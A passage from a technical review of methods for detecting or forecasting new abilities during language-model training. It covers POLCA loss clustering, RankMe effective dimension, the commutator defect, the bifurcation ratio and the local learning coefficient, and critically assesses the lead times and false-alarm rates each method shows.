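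The method also assumes that each token depends on a single skill, which Michaud and colleagues call unrealistic. In one experiment by Minniti and colleagues, each of 32 tasks depended on two skills, computing a parity of its own and computing a parity that all the tasks shared. The loss on one such task dropped to about half a bit when the network learned one parity, stayed there, and dropped again when it learned the other. If a token needed a dozen skills, its loss would fall in steps so small that the decline would look smooth, and neither that loss nor the average would show much of a change.

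### POLCA step by step

Kangaslahti and colleagues designed Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) for tokens of this kind. It is based on the idea that different skills may depend on movement in different directions in weight space, where each weight is one dimension and each checkpoint is a point. A token's loss might then drop sharply along one direction while its total loss hardly changes. The method has five steps.

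1. **Choose the directions.** At regular checkpoints, they estimate the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around the current weights. They take the direction of strongest curvature that is perpendicular to all the directions chosen before and add it to the list. At the end they drop any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run, since it probably reflects the weights swinging back and forth.

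2. **Split each change in loss.** For token x, direction b and two consecutive checkpoints, the contribution is approximately

   ⟨b, g_t(x)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩,

   where g_t(x) is the gradient of the token's loss, θ_t is the list of weights at checkpoint t, and the angle brackets pick out the part of a vector that lies along b. In words, this is the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved. They add a correction for curvature, which made little difference in practice.

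3. **Add up the contributions.** Summing them from the start of training gives a curve for each token in each direction, called the projected loss.

4. **Cluster the curves.** They do this separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several groups. They first remove tokens whose projected loss rises along the direction, which took out almost half of them on average. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of similar curves and sets outliers aside.

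5. **Date the breakthrough.** The start is the time t that maximises

   [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

   which compares the change over the next Δ steps with the change over the last Δ steps. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average start comes after the ordinary loss has gone flat.

An invented example shows what the second step can reveal. Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −5 nats per unit along one direction and +2 along another, and the weights move by 0.02 along the first and 0.03 along the second. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.10 nats and the second raises it by 0.06. The token's ordinary loss falls by only 0.04 nats, less than half the reduction from the first movement.

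Kangaslahti and colleagues write the formula in the last step for the loss, but on a falling curve the expression is largest where the drop levels off. It finds the start of the drop if f instead measures improvement, meaning how far the loss has fallen so far. With Δ = 100, suppose the improvement is 0 at step 1,900, 0.1 at step 2,000, 1.0 at step 2,100 and 1.2 at step 2,200. The expression is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 at step 2,000 and 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 at step 2,100, so the breakthrough starts at step 2,000.

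### What POLCA found in arithmetic and English

In the first test, a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed 5,000 answer digits through 10,000 training steps, using 50 directions. Afterwards they used their own labels to find the cluster with the highest share of carries. They also counted the clusters with a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat.

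| What they clustered | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss | 0.524 | 0% |
| Loss split by single weights (LCA) | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with Hessian directions | 0.973 | 35.5% |

LCA, or Loss Change Allocation, is the older method that POLCA modifies. Two random digits add up to ten or more 45% of the time, so a cluster that is 51% carries has hardly separated them. At 97% the separation is nearly complete, but this figure is for the best cluster across all directions, and Kangaslahti and colleagues could identify it only because they had the labels. That cluster also contained only 74% of the carries that the algorithm had not set aside as outliers. On F1, a score that combines purity and coverage, POLCA's lead over LCA is smaller, at 0.84 against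 0.78.

The control with random directions separated carries fairly well, so much of that success comes from splitting the loss by direction. But it found almost no hidden breakthroughs, so the 35.5% depends heavily on choosing directions from the Hessian. When Kangaslahti and colleagues used the checkpoints in random order, the share was still 30.4%. They did not run POLCA on a model that had no late skill to learn, so it isn't clear how many breakthroughs it would find in such a model.

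The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia and tracked the loss on 12,600 tokens. Clusters based on ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training. With POLCA, some clusters had sudden changes in projected loss while their ordinary loss changed smoothly. One cluster contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". Along the same direction, the projected loss on similar-looking phrases that were items in a list moved the opposite way, as if the model were learning to tell the two apart.

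Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. An automatic rule based on parts of speech produced the descriptions, which the researchers refined by hand after reading typical examples. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that the rule missed other meaningful clusters. It detects little besides grammar, so it would miss a skill with no grammatical pattern, such as recalling a date. Other researchers cluster tokens by their susceptibilities, meaning how parts of the network respond to a slight change in the data. This may give another way to describe a change that has begun.

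### Could it give a warning?

As published, POLCA analyzes a completed training run. The directions come from checkpoints throughout training, and a filter drops some of them by comparing the first checkpoint with the last. The clustering uses whole curves. The formula for a breakthrough needs the value Δ steps later, and picking the maximum requires every value up to the end of the run.

An online version would have to do without all of this. The list of directions would be the easiest part to adapt, because the algorithm builds it one checkpoint at a time and could stop at the present one. But the direction that a future skill will use may not stand out yet. Instead of finding the maximum acceleration, a developer could set a level of acceleration that triggers an alarm. In the arithmetic run, where Δ was 100, the alarm could go off no earlier than 100 steps after the start of a breakthrough.

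Clustering is harder to adapt. Before a skill begins to form, the tokens that need it have flat loss curves, but so do many tokens that will never improve. The shapes of the curves don't distinguish the two groups until the losses on the tokens that need the skill start to fall together. By then the change is under way, so clustering can detect it but not forecast it. Monitoring hundreds of clusters would also create many more chances for a false alarm.

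Such a monitor could still give some notice in two ways. If a drop takes 2,000 training steps and the alarm sounds after 200, the developer has 1,800 steps before the drop is complete. And if an ability needs several skills, a hidden breakthrough in one could come well before the ability itself, as the staircase curves of Minniti and colleagues suggest. A model might learn to carry, for example, some time before it reliably gets whole sums right. But a task between two drops looks much like one that has stopped improving, so the first drop doesn't show that a second is coming. Kangaslahti and colleagues report no lead times for either model.

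This work comes closest to forecasting in an experiment on choosing training data. Wang and colleagues fitted a power law to the loss curve of each candidate text sample and extrapolated it. From step 1,000 of a new run, they trained more often on the samples with the largest predicted improvement. The model reached the same validation loss about 1.12 times as fast as one trained normally, so the extrapolations contained some information about what the model could learn next. But a power law is smooth and cannot predict that a flat loss curve is about to drop. Wang and colleagues also describe the fitting as offline computation that repeated runs on the same pool of data can share, so the method relies on having already tracked the losses on those samples.

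An earlier run can also show roughly when a later run will learn particular examples. Wang and colleagues trained two models on an arithmetic task, using different mixtures of easy and hard problems, and compared the order in which they learned 5,955 validation examples. The correlation between the two orders was 0.87, and they differed more for examples learned late. They then resumed one run from three different checkpoints and, each time, increased the share of examples that the model had learned at a particular stage of the original run. This helped most when that stage was close to the checkpoint, while examples from much later stages helped little over the next 10,000 steps.

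That second result hints at a way to test what a model is close to learning. If the model improves quickly on a group of examples when it gets more of them, it is probably close to learning that group, and nobody has to say what the examples have in common. Snell and colleagues similarly train a weak model on a task to see how near the ability is, but they start from a named task. The test would require a separate short training run for each group. It would also require another source of groups, because Wang and colleagues took theirs from a timetable that would not include a novel ability.

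The computation required is a further obstacle for POLCA but not for ordinary losses. Processing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Recording the losses on 10 million tokens at 1,000 checkpoints would therefore take as much computation as training on 3.3 billion tokens, about 0.02% of a run on 15 trillion. About 1,000 of those 10 million tokens would need the skill from the start of this section, far more than the four that suffice once someone has found which tokens need it.

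POLCA needs much more computation and storage. It takes a separate gradient for every token at every checkpoint, 2.5 million in all for the small arithmetic model. Each direction has as many numbers as the model has weights, so fifty directions for a 70-billion-parameter model would fill about 14 terabytes at four bytes per number. Kangaslahti and colleagues say the two main barriers to using POLCA on larger models are computing the Hessian and the need for frequent checkpoints. They think directions that take less computation to find would work almost as well, since even random ones separated the carries. This is doubtful for early warning, because the random directions missed nearly all the late breakthroughs.

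### One prefix as a task

A simpler approach treats one piece of text as a task, without clustering. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models a prefix, such as a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number. They dated the ability's emergence to the first checkpoint where the model's top choice was the correct next token.

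Each Pythia run has 154 public checkpoints, but finding when the change happened takes only about eight tests. A binary search tests the middle checkpoint, keeps the half of the run in which the answer goes from wrong to right, and repeats. This works only if a model that starts answering correctly continues to do so, and Baherwani and colleagues checked that this held. They searched runs for five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. The tasks were repeating a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

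Larger models acquired the abilities earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints. For most of the run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or roughly 2 billion tokens, so a jump that looks instantaneous could have taken hundreds of steps.

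A plot of probability can also hide early progress that the loss would show. If the probability of the correct token rises from 0.001 to 0.02, the line barely leaves the bottom of the plot, but the loss falls by 3 nats. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found therefore don't rule out a gradual improvement beforehand. For early warning from single prefixes, the loss is a better measure than the probability.

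The random timing seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the loss on a given token dropped at similar times in three runs with different seeds. Model size and task difficulty may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' model was several times larger than the biggest one that Baherwani and colleagues tested. They also showed only representative tokens, while Baherwani and colleagues' prefixes were chosen to test abilities that small models struggle to learn. If hard abilities are the ones that emerge at random times, a timetable from an earlier run would be least reliable for the changes that developers most want to predict.

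Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause of the jumps. They took the attention patterns of a model just after an ability had emerged and inserted them into the previous checkpoint, leaving everything else unchanged. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. So the earlier checkpoint already had most of what the ability required, but its attention wasn't on the right parts of the text. This is strong causal evidence, but a forecaster can't use the method before a jump because it requires attention patterns from the later checkpoint.

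They also trained small models on a puzzle in which the right attention pattern is known. Two heads narrowed their attention to a few positions during the same short window when the loss on one output token collapsed. It is easy to measure how narrowly a head attends without naming a skill, but in this case the narrowing happened along with the drop in loss, not before it.

In ordinary text, the correct answer for every prefix is the next token, so a developer could date every token in a large text this way. But a single date would not show when a model learned a skill. Different examples of the same copying task emerged at different checkpoints, even though the model used many of the same attention heads for them. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn how to do something all at once but learn when to do it case by case.

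### Abilities that the text never calls for

All these methods need at least one token whose prediction depends on the ability, so rare skills require a lot of text. If a skill matters for 1 token in 100 million, a text of 10 million tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no such token. A text needs about 300 million tokens to have a 95% chance of containing at least one, and a single token is not enough to form a cluster.

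For other abilities, more text of the same kind would not help. The loss measures one prediction at a time, and the model always sees the true text up to that point. The loss therefore doesn't measure whether a model can work through a long task that requires it to build on its own earlier steps and recover from its own mistakes. It also doesn't show how the model would respond to a kind of request that appears nowhere in the text. For example, it would not have shown the improvement that came from asking models to write out their steps.

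If no token in the evaluation text requires an ability, no token's loss will directly reflect it. The ability's components might lower the loss on other tokens that need them, but a developer would see these as several small, unrelated improvements unless they already knew that the components together add up to something new.

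## Do changes in effective dimension come before a new ability?

Token losses can reveal a change that has already begun, but a model's internal states might change sooner. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can measure how many independent directions these lists vary in, which is called their effective dimension. It changes before models learn some abilities, but usually very early in training, and it also changes in runs where the ability never appears.

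### Counting the directions in use

Suppose a researcher runs 200 texts through a model and keeps one hidden state of 512 numbers from each. The result is a table with 200 rows and 512 columns. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in this table and gives each one a singular value, σ_i, which is larger the more the hidden states extend along it. RankMe turns these values into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

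RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), with p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j.

If four directions have equal shares, the entropy is ln 4 and RankMe is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.168 and RankMe is about 1.18, because one direction accounts for nearly all of the total.

A related measure, the spectral decay rate, is the exponent α of a power law, i^(−α), fitted to the variances along these directions, where i is a variance's rank from largest to smallest. A larger α means the variances fall off faster, so the hidden states vary mainly along fewer directions.

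### Three phases of pretraining

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked both measures through the public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The loss fell steadily, but RankMe fell, rose and then fell again.

| Phase | RankMe | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
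| Warmup | collapses | repeated itself and ignored the context |
| Entropy-seeking | grows two- to threefold | matched the statistics of short phrases in its training data more and more closely |
| Compression-seeking | contracts | became much better at answering factual questions |

To measure the match with short phrases, Li and colleagues built a lookup model that finds the longest matching phrase in the training data and counts what came next. They then correlated its probabilities with the language model's. The correlation peaked late in the second phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly at about the time the correlation levelled off. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved throughout both later phases.

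The turn from expansion to compression therefore came at roughly the same time as the jump on TriviaQA, which makes it closer to a detection than a forecast. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational". They also reproduced the three phases in a very simple linear model, as long as some tokens were more common than others and the hidden states had fewer dimensions than there were tokens to choose from. When they removed either condition, the compression phase disappeared. Ordinary language models meet both conditions, so the phases may well appear whatever abilities a model goes on to learn.

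RankMe could also miss a skill. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia 1B, its SciQ accuracy fell from 84% to 23%, roughly the level of guessing. Accuracy stayed at 85% when they deleted only those ten. The model evidently relies on many directions with little variance, and a change confined to a few of them would barely affect RankMe.

### Eight tasks in six sizes of network

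In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) tested whether the geometry changes before an ability arrives, which Li and colleagues did not do. The study used networks of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each network learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing two numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three difficulty levels, giving 144 combinations of task, level and size. A task counted as acquired when the network got at least half of the examples right at three checkpoints in a row. Networks met this criterion in 142 combinations, between step 100 and step 56,000.

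Billa computed RankMe for each task separately, from the last layer's hidden states on 200 examples of that task. In every task and at every size, it dropped sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Billa treated the lowest point as the signal and called it a precursor if it came before the network acquired the task. (The values are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who applied the formula to variances, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. For singular values in the ratio 3:1:1:1, Billa's version gives 3.46 and theirs gives 2.31.)

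In the smallest network, Billa compared RankMe with four other measures on the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication). The network learned eight of the nine combinations of hard task and level.

| Measure | What it describes | Came before acquisition | Quality of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | directions used by the hidden states | 8 of 8 | clear drop and recovery |
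| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | strongest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8 | swings widely between checkpoints |
| Gradient covariance rank | variety of gradients across batches | 8 of 8 | noisy |
| Gradient effective rank | variety of gradients across single examples | 3 of 8 | usually too late |
| Local learning coefficient (LLC) | how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss | no distinct event | peaks near step 400, then declines |

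RankMe was also among the fastest measures to compute, at about one second per checkpoint, compared with 85 seconds for gradient effective rank. Billa then computed it at all six sizes with three random seeds, and its minimum came before acquisition in all 54 combinations of hard task, size and seed. A separate breakdown by size gives 89%, or eight of nine, for the networks with 25 and 85 million parameters, possibly because it includes the easiest level. The 85-million-parameter network had learned to multiply single digits by step 500, when RankMe could still have been falling.

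That is also why easy tasks had no precursor in the larger networks. These networks learned to copy, reverse and compare within a few hundred steps, during the collapse. RankMe measured early in training separated hard tasks from easy ones 93% of the time, but within either group it predicted the order of learning no better than chance. A developer who knew that a model would learn both addition and multiplication could not use RankMe to tell which it would learn first.

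Billa also trained probes to read the correct answer from a network's hidden states just before the network learned each task. In the smallest network, the probe got 75% of the tokens right on two-digit addition, while the network got 43% of whole answers right. This gap could come from the scoring effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described rather than from hidden knowledge, since a three-digit answer with each token right 75% of the time would be entirely right about 42% of the time. Copying five digits gives better evidence of hidden knowledge, because the probe got 81% of tokens right, which would make about 35% of whole answers right, and the network got none. Even so, the probe is itself trained on the task, and Billa notes that on some tasks it does well even when the network's weights are still random.

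The last test used three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. On seven sets of prompts, covering grammar, analogies, arithmetic and other skills, RankMe fell by 50–90% within the first few hundred steps and partly recovered. None of the seven showed a precursor, which Billa expected because these tasks are easy for models of that size. Billa then searched seven more benchmarks for a hard one and chose logical deduction, which involves working out the order of several objects from clues. The largest model solved none of these puzzles up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. RankMe on the puzzles reached its minimum at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports a gap of roughly 49,000 steps between that recovery and the ability.

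The size of that gap depends on when we say the ability arrives. The 49,000-step figure seems to be measured from step 1,000 to step 50,000, when the model still solved only one puzzle in four. Under the 50% rule that Billa used for the small networks, the gap would be about 142,000 steps. If we count the first correct answers as the arrival, the gap could be as short as 9,000 steps.

### A collapse that comes before everything

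The collapse came before the ability in all 18 hard-task cases, but it happened at the same early stage for every task. At the middle difficulty level, no network learned a hard task before step 2,600, so an alarm that went off at step 1,000 of every run, without measuring anything, would also have come first in all 18 cases. Billa also looked for the minimum only within the first 10,000 steps, so it had to come before anything learned later, such as two-digit multiplication, which took at least 43,000 steps.

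The runs in which a network never learned a task are more informative, but there are few of them. The smallest network never learned two-digit multiplication, and Billa left this case out of the precursor rates. Since RankMe collapsed for all eight tasks at all six sizes, it presumably collapsed here as well, which would make it a false alarm. (The largest network did not learn two-digit multiplication either, but Billa stopped that run at step 18,000, before the network could have been expected to.)

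Pythia is a clearer case. On the logical deduction puzzles, RankMe in the 410-million-parameter model fell to 6.8 at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. The 2.8-billion-parameter model followed much the same pattern, with a minimum of 7.8. RankMe at step 1,000 therefore gave the same reason to expect the ability in both models, but the smaller model's accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%.

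A better test would remove multiplication from the training data and still compute RankMe on multiplication examples. The collapse would probably still appear, because in Pythia it appeared on every set of prompts when the model had learned almost nothing. Billa tried to test whether the collapse matters for later learning by freezing one layer of the smallest network for the first 1,000 steps. The effects varied between seeds. In one run, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, but the network later learned two-digit multiplication, which it did not learn without the freeze. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence.

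The floor that RankMe reaches might still reflect the task. For modular arithmetic it was close to 2 at every size. Billa suggests that this is because the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found uses a circle, which lies in two dimensions. However, the networks could not yet do modular arithmetic when RankMe was at its floor. In addition, the main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies, each with its own circle, so the full method would need about ten dimensions.

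All of these measurements also required knowing the skill in advance, because Billa needed 200 examples of each task. A developer with those examples could track the loss on the correct answers instead, and RankMe did not change before that loss did. For every hard task at five network sizes, the log-probability of the correct answer had already made a quarter of its eventual improvement when RankMe reached its minimum. The networks got at most 10% of answers right at that point, and much of this early gain may have come from learning which characters an answer can contain.

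### What happens when tasks are pooled

Researchers can compute RankMe on ordinary text without naming a task, as Li and colleagues did. But pooling all the tokens then dilutes the effect of a rare skill, just as averaging the loss does. Suppose a model's hidden states use ten directions equally, so RankMe is 10, and a skill matters for 1 token in 10,000. At first, the hidden states of those tokens lie along one of the ten directions. As the model learns the skill, half of their variance moves to a new direction. RankMe computed on those tokens alone doubles from 1 to 2, but computed on all tokens, using variances, it rises only from 10 to about 10.004.

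Timing adds to the problem, because if the model's representation of one task contracts while that of another expands, the two changes partly cancel in the pooled figure. Billa says this is why the LLC and the Hessian for the whole loss were worse signals than RankMe for a single task. A compromise would be to compute RankMe for groups of tokens whose losses fall together. This doesn't require naming a skill, but the groups can be identified only once the losses have started to fall.

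Effective rank also depends on how developers train the model. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models, varying the model size, amount of data, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. They applied the same entropy formula to the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final hidden state into a score for every possible token. Models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, but the relationship was loose. Among 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Larger batches raised effective rank without reliably improving the model, and low weight decay reduced it with no consistent effect on performance.

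Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the popular explanation that some small Pythia models get worse late in training because their effective rank falls too far. In Pythia-14M, the loss did rise as the rank dropped sharply. But a similar model they trained themselves reached a much lower rank, more gradually, without getting worse. They also found that the effective rank of final-layer hidden states varied little between training setups and did not explain the differences in performance.

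These are mostly comparisons between finished models, so a change in effective rank within one run could still precede a new ability. But they make it hard to choose a threshold for an alarm, because an effective rank that is normal with one batch size could be unusual with another. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing such measures only between models with matched training settings.

### The path of the weights

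Other researchers have looked for signals that don't need examples of the skill, for instance in the path that the weights follow during training. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained small transformers on six arithmetic operations modulo 97. The models grokked four of the operations, including addition and multiplication, but never generalised on the other two, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab.

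Xu saved the attention weights every 100 steps, subtracted their starting values and looked for the directions in which the weights' path through training varied most. In the runs that grokked, a single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variance, so the path was close to a straight line. Some concentration is expected, because a long random walk in many dimensions also has about 61% of its variance along one direction. The real paths were still 5 to 20 standard deviations more concentrated than the random walks Xu simulated. But runs without weight decay, which did not grok, were also moderately concentrated.

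The concentration could serve as a warning if it changed before grokking. A follow-up paper, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), tracked it during training on two more tasks, Dyck and SCAN. In Dyck, a network reads a string of brackets and predicts how deeply nested each position is. In SCAN, it translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. On Dyck, the concentration began to fall at step 600 of one run, 2,300 steps before the network generalised. On SCAN, it kept rising through the transition, so a developer waiting for it to fall would have had no warning.

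### The commutator defect

Xu's main signal, the commutator defect, measures whether the order of two training steps matters. It takes two batches of training data, A and B, and updates the weights on A and then B. It then goes back to the starting weights and updates them on B and then A. If θ_AB and θ_BA are the two results, g_A and g_B are the gradients and η is the step size, the defect is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ · ‖η g_B‖).

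If moving the weights didn't change the gradient for each batch, the order of the steps would make no difference and D would be 0. When the loss is more curved, the first step changes the gradient for the second more, and the two results end up further apart. For example, if both steps have length 0.001 and the results are 0.00002 apart, D is 20. Computing D takes four gradient calculations per pair of batches. It uses only training batches, so nobody has to name a skill or write a test for it.

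The alarm goes off when D exceeds both 20 and ten times the median of its first three measurements. In all 12 runs that grokked with the main settings, it went off 600 to 1,600 steps (mean 1,117) before the network got 90% of the test examples right. This is a substantial lead, since the networks took about 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average to reach that level, depending on the operation.

In the controls, the two operations that never generalised, D rose to between 30 and 50 times its early value, well past the tenfold alarm level. In the runs that grokked, it eventually rose by a factor of at least 513, compared with at most 47 in the controls, so a threshold of 100 would have separated the two groups. But Xu found that their curves overlapped early on. A higher threshold would therefore have shortened the lead time, and Xu does not report how much would have been left. Xu concludes that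 a rise in D is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

The follow-up found positive leads on both new tasks. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs generalised, and the alarm came first in 11 of them and never went off in the other. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs generalised, and the per-run results list a positive lead for all 15. But the alarm did little to predict when the transition would come. In three SCAN runs that differed only in their random seed, it went off at steps 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500, and the networks generalised 800, 2,500 and 14,500 steps later.

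In each of three Dyck runs, the alarm went off at step 200, about as early as it could after the measurements that set its baseline. Its lead over the transition therefore depended almost entirely on how the transition was defined. The leads were 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps if the network had to stay above 98% on the test, but 400, 1,200 and 800 steps in the same runs if it only had to reach 95% once.

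Xu fits the leads with a power law, in which the lead grows slightly faster than the time to grokking. For SCAN,

lead = 0.149 · t^1.18,

where t is the step at which the network generalises. Xu takes this to mean that slower training gives proportionally more warning. At the slowest learning rate on SCAN, the alarm indeed went off at step 3,000 of the 115,000 that the network needed. However, a forecaster can't use the formula directly, because t is what they want to know. The formula also can't hold for long runs, since a lead can never be longer than t. Beyond about 39,000 steps the predicted lead is longer than the whole wait, and for the slowest run it is about 140,000 steps, against 112,000 observed.

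The follow-up reports "no false positives" in six control runs without weight decay, meaning that none of those networks generalised. The alarm could still have gone off in them, but Xu doesn't report how often, so there is no false-alarm rate for SCAN or Dyck.

One of Xu's other measurements did separate grokking runs from controls. It is the square of the second singular value of the most recent weight updates minus the square of the third. In modular arithmetic, this gap shrank in all 12 runs that grokked, by a factor of 15 to 111, and in only 1 of 12 controls without weight decay. But Xu calculated the shrinkage up to the grokking step, which gives no lead time. Weight decay can also affect the size of the updates, and therefore the gap, whether or not a new ability is forming.

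Xu also intervened on training to test whether the curvature plays a causal role. On Dyck, a single push in the direction that increases D made the network generalise about 50% sooner. On SCAN, mild noise sped up generalisation by about 32%, but a strong push prevented it within the time allowed. In modular arithmetic, pushes had no effect, whether along that direction or in random ones. Restricting updates to the main directions of the path delayed or prevented grokking, which suggests that grokking needs movement outside them. But at full strength, restricting updates to 16 random directions also prevented grokking.

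As with the distance measure ρ of Barak and colleagues, a rise in D is easy to interpret here because the network has only one thing left to learn. Xu has not tested D on large language models.

### The bifurcation ratio

A signal based on hidden states, without task examples, comes from Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*. Yang fits a set of bell-shaped clusters to the hidden states as the network trains, without letting the fit influence the network. All the clusters have the same width, described by the precision β, which is 1 divided by their variance. If the clusters are wide compared with the spread of the hidden states, the best fit puts them all in the same place, at the mean. Once they are narrow enough, this arrangement becomes unstable and they separate along the direction in which the hidden states vary most. Yang proves that this happens at the critical precision

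β_c = 1/λ_max,

where λ_max is the variance of the hidden states in that direction. The bifurcation ratio is β/β_c, which equals λ_max divided by the variance of a cluster. If λ_max is 4 and the clusters have a variance of 5, the ratio is 0.8 and they stay together. If their variance shrinks to 2, the ratio is 2 and they split.

Yang interprets the ratio passing 1 as the point when the network's hidden states can first support separate concepts. In a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97, the ratio passed 1 at about step 37, and the network generalised at about step 8,900. Yang describes this as a warning that came some 8,400 steps before test accuracy moved, counting from step 100.

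The controls show that the crossing is a poor guide to whether a network will generalise. Yang trained 15 networks in five setups, and the ratio passed 1 between steps 34 and 60 in every network. The three without weight decay did not generalise in the 50,000 steps for which Yang followed them, although their ratio eventually rose higher than in any network that did. They might have generalised later, since networks with weak weight decay took up to about 147,000 steps on average. But at step 100 the ratio would not have distinguished them from the rest.

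The step at which the ratio crossed 1 did not help predict when the networks would generalise either. With a weight decay of 1.0, the ratio crossed 1 at about step 37 and the networks generalised at about step 8,900. With a weight decay of 0.3, it crossed at about step 36 and they generalised at about step 38,150. Yang can predict the generalisation times fairly well from a power law in the weight decay, which the developer knows before training starts, and the ratio adds nothing to that prediction in these runs. The timing of the crossing must also depend partly on the initial cluster width that the researcher chooses and on how quickly the fit adjusts it.

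In image models, the ratio responded early to changes in training. When Yang removed one of the safeguards that keep the hidden states from collapsing, the ratio differed from that of a healthy run by epoch 2, while the accuracy of the model's groupings did not differ until epoch 10. Reducing the batch size also moved the ratio by epoch 2, but that model reached a higher accuracy, about 70% compared with 55% for the healthy run. An early difference in the ratio could therefore mean improvement or damage. Yang ran each condition only once and chose the thresholds after seeing the results.

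Yang could not observe a crossing in language models directly. In Pythia-160M, the hidden states vary about 380 times as much along their main direction as along an average one, so the ratio is already above 1 when the measurement begins. Yang instead trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into features, on a fully trained Pythia model, and the autoencoder did go through a crossing. When the autoencoder was 5% of the way through training, Yang ranked its features by how consistently each responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns. By the end of training, the top tenth had an average consistency of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 by chance. The ranking did forecast which features the autoencoder would end up with, but it could not forecast a new ability in the language model, which had already finished training.

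## Does the learning coefficient move before a transition or with it?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely a network's weights can vary around their current values without raising the loss. Like the commutator defect, it needs only training data, so no one has to specify a capability in advance. In experiments so far, the LLC has mostly changed during transitions rather than before them. The mathematical theory behind the LLC covers sudden changes and helps to explain this timing.

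### Counting nearby low-loss weights

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the measure through a volume. Suppose a network's weights are at a minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent that describes how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ.

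The full definition also allows for a logarithmic factor. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the settings within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε, a length of 2ε^(1/2), so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first range from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. A lower LLC therefore means that the weights can move further before the loss rises by a small ε. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

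The losses w² and 100w² both have an LLC of 1/2, even though the second rises much faster, so the LLC does not measure steepness. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve an error that is already small.

If the loss were quadratic in every weight, the learning coefficient λ would be half the number of weights. In real networks it is lower, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it often leaves the function unchanged. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers statistical models with this property and treats λ as a measure of their complexity.

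### Estimating the LLC from a checkpoint

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by adding noise to the weights:

1. Start from the saved weights, w*.
2. Take a few hundred small steps. Each step combines a push that lowers the loss on a batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and random noise.
3. Average the loss over the points visited, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by a constant:

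   λ̂ = nβ · [average loss near w* − loss at w*].

Here n is the number of samples, and β controls how strongly the loss restrains the noise. The one-weight examples show why this works. If we ignore the pull towards w*, the average loss of the noisy weight is 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4.

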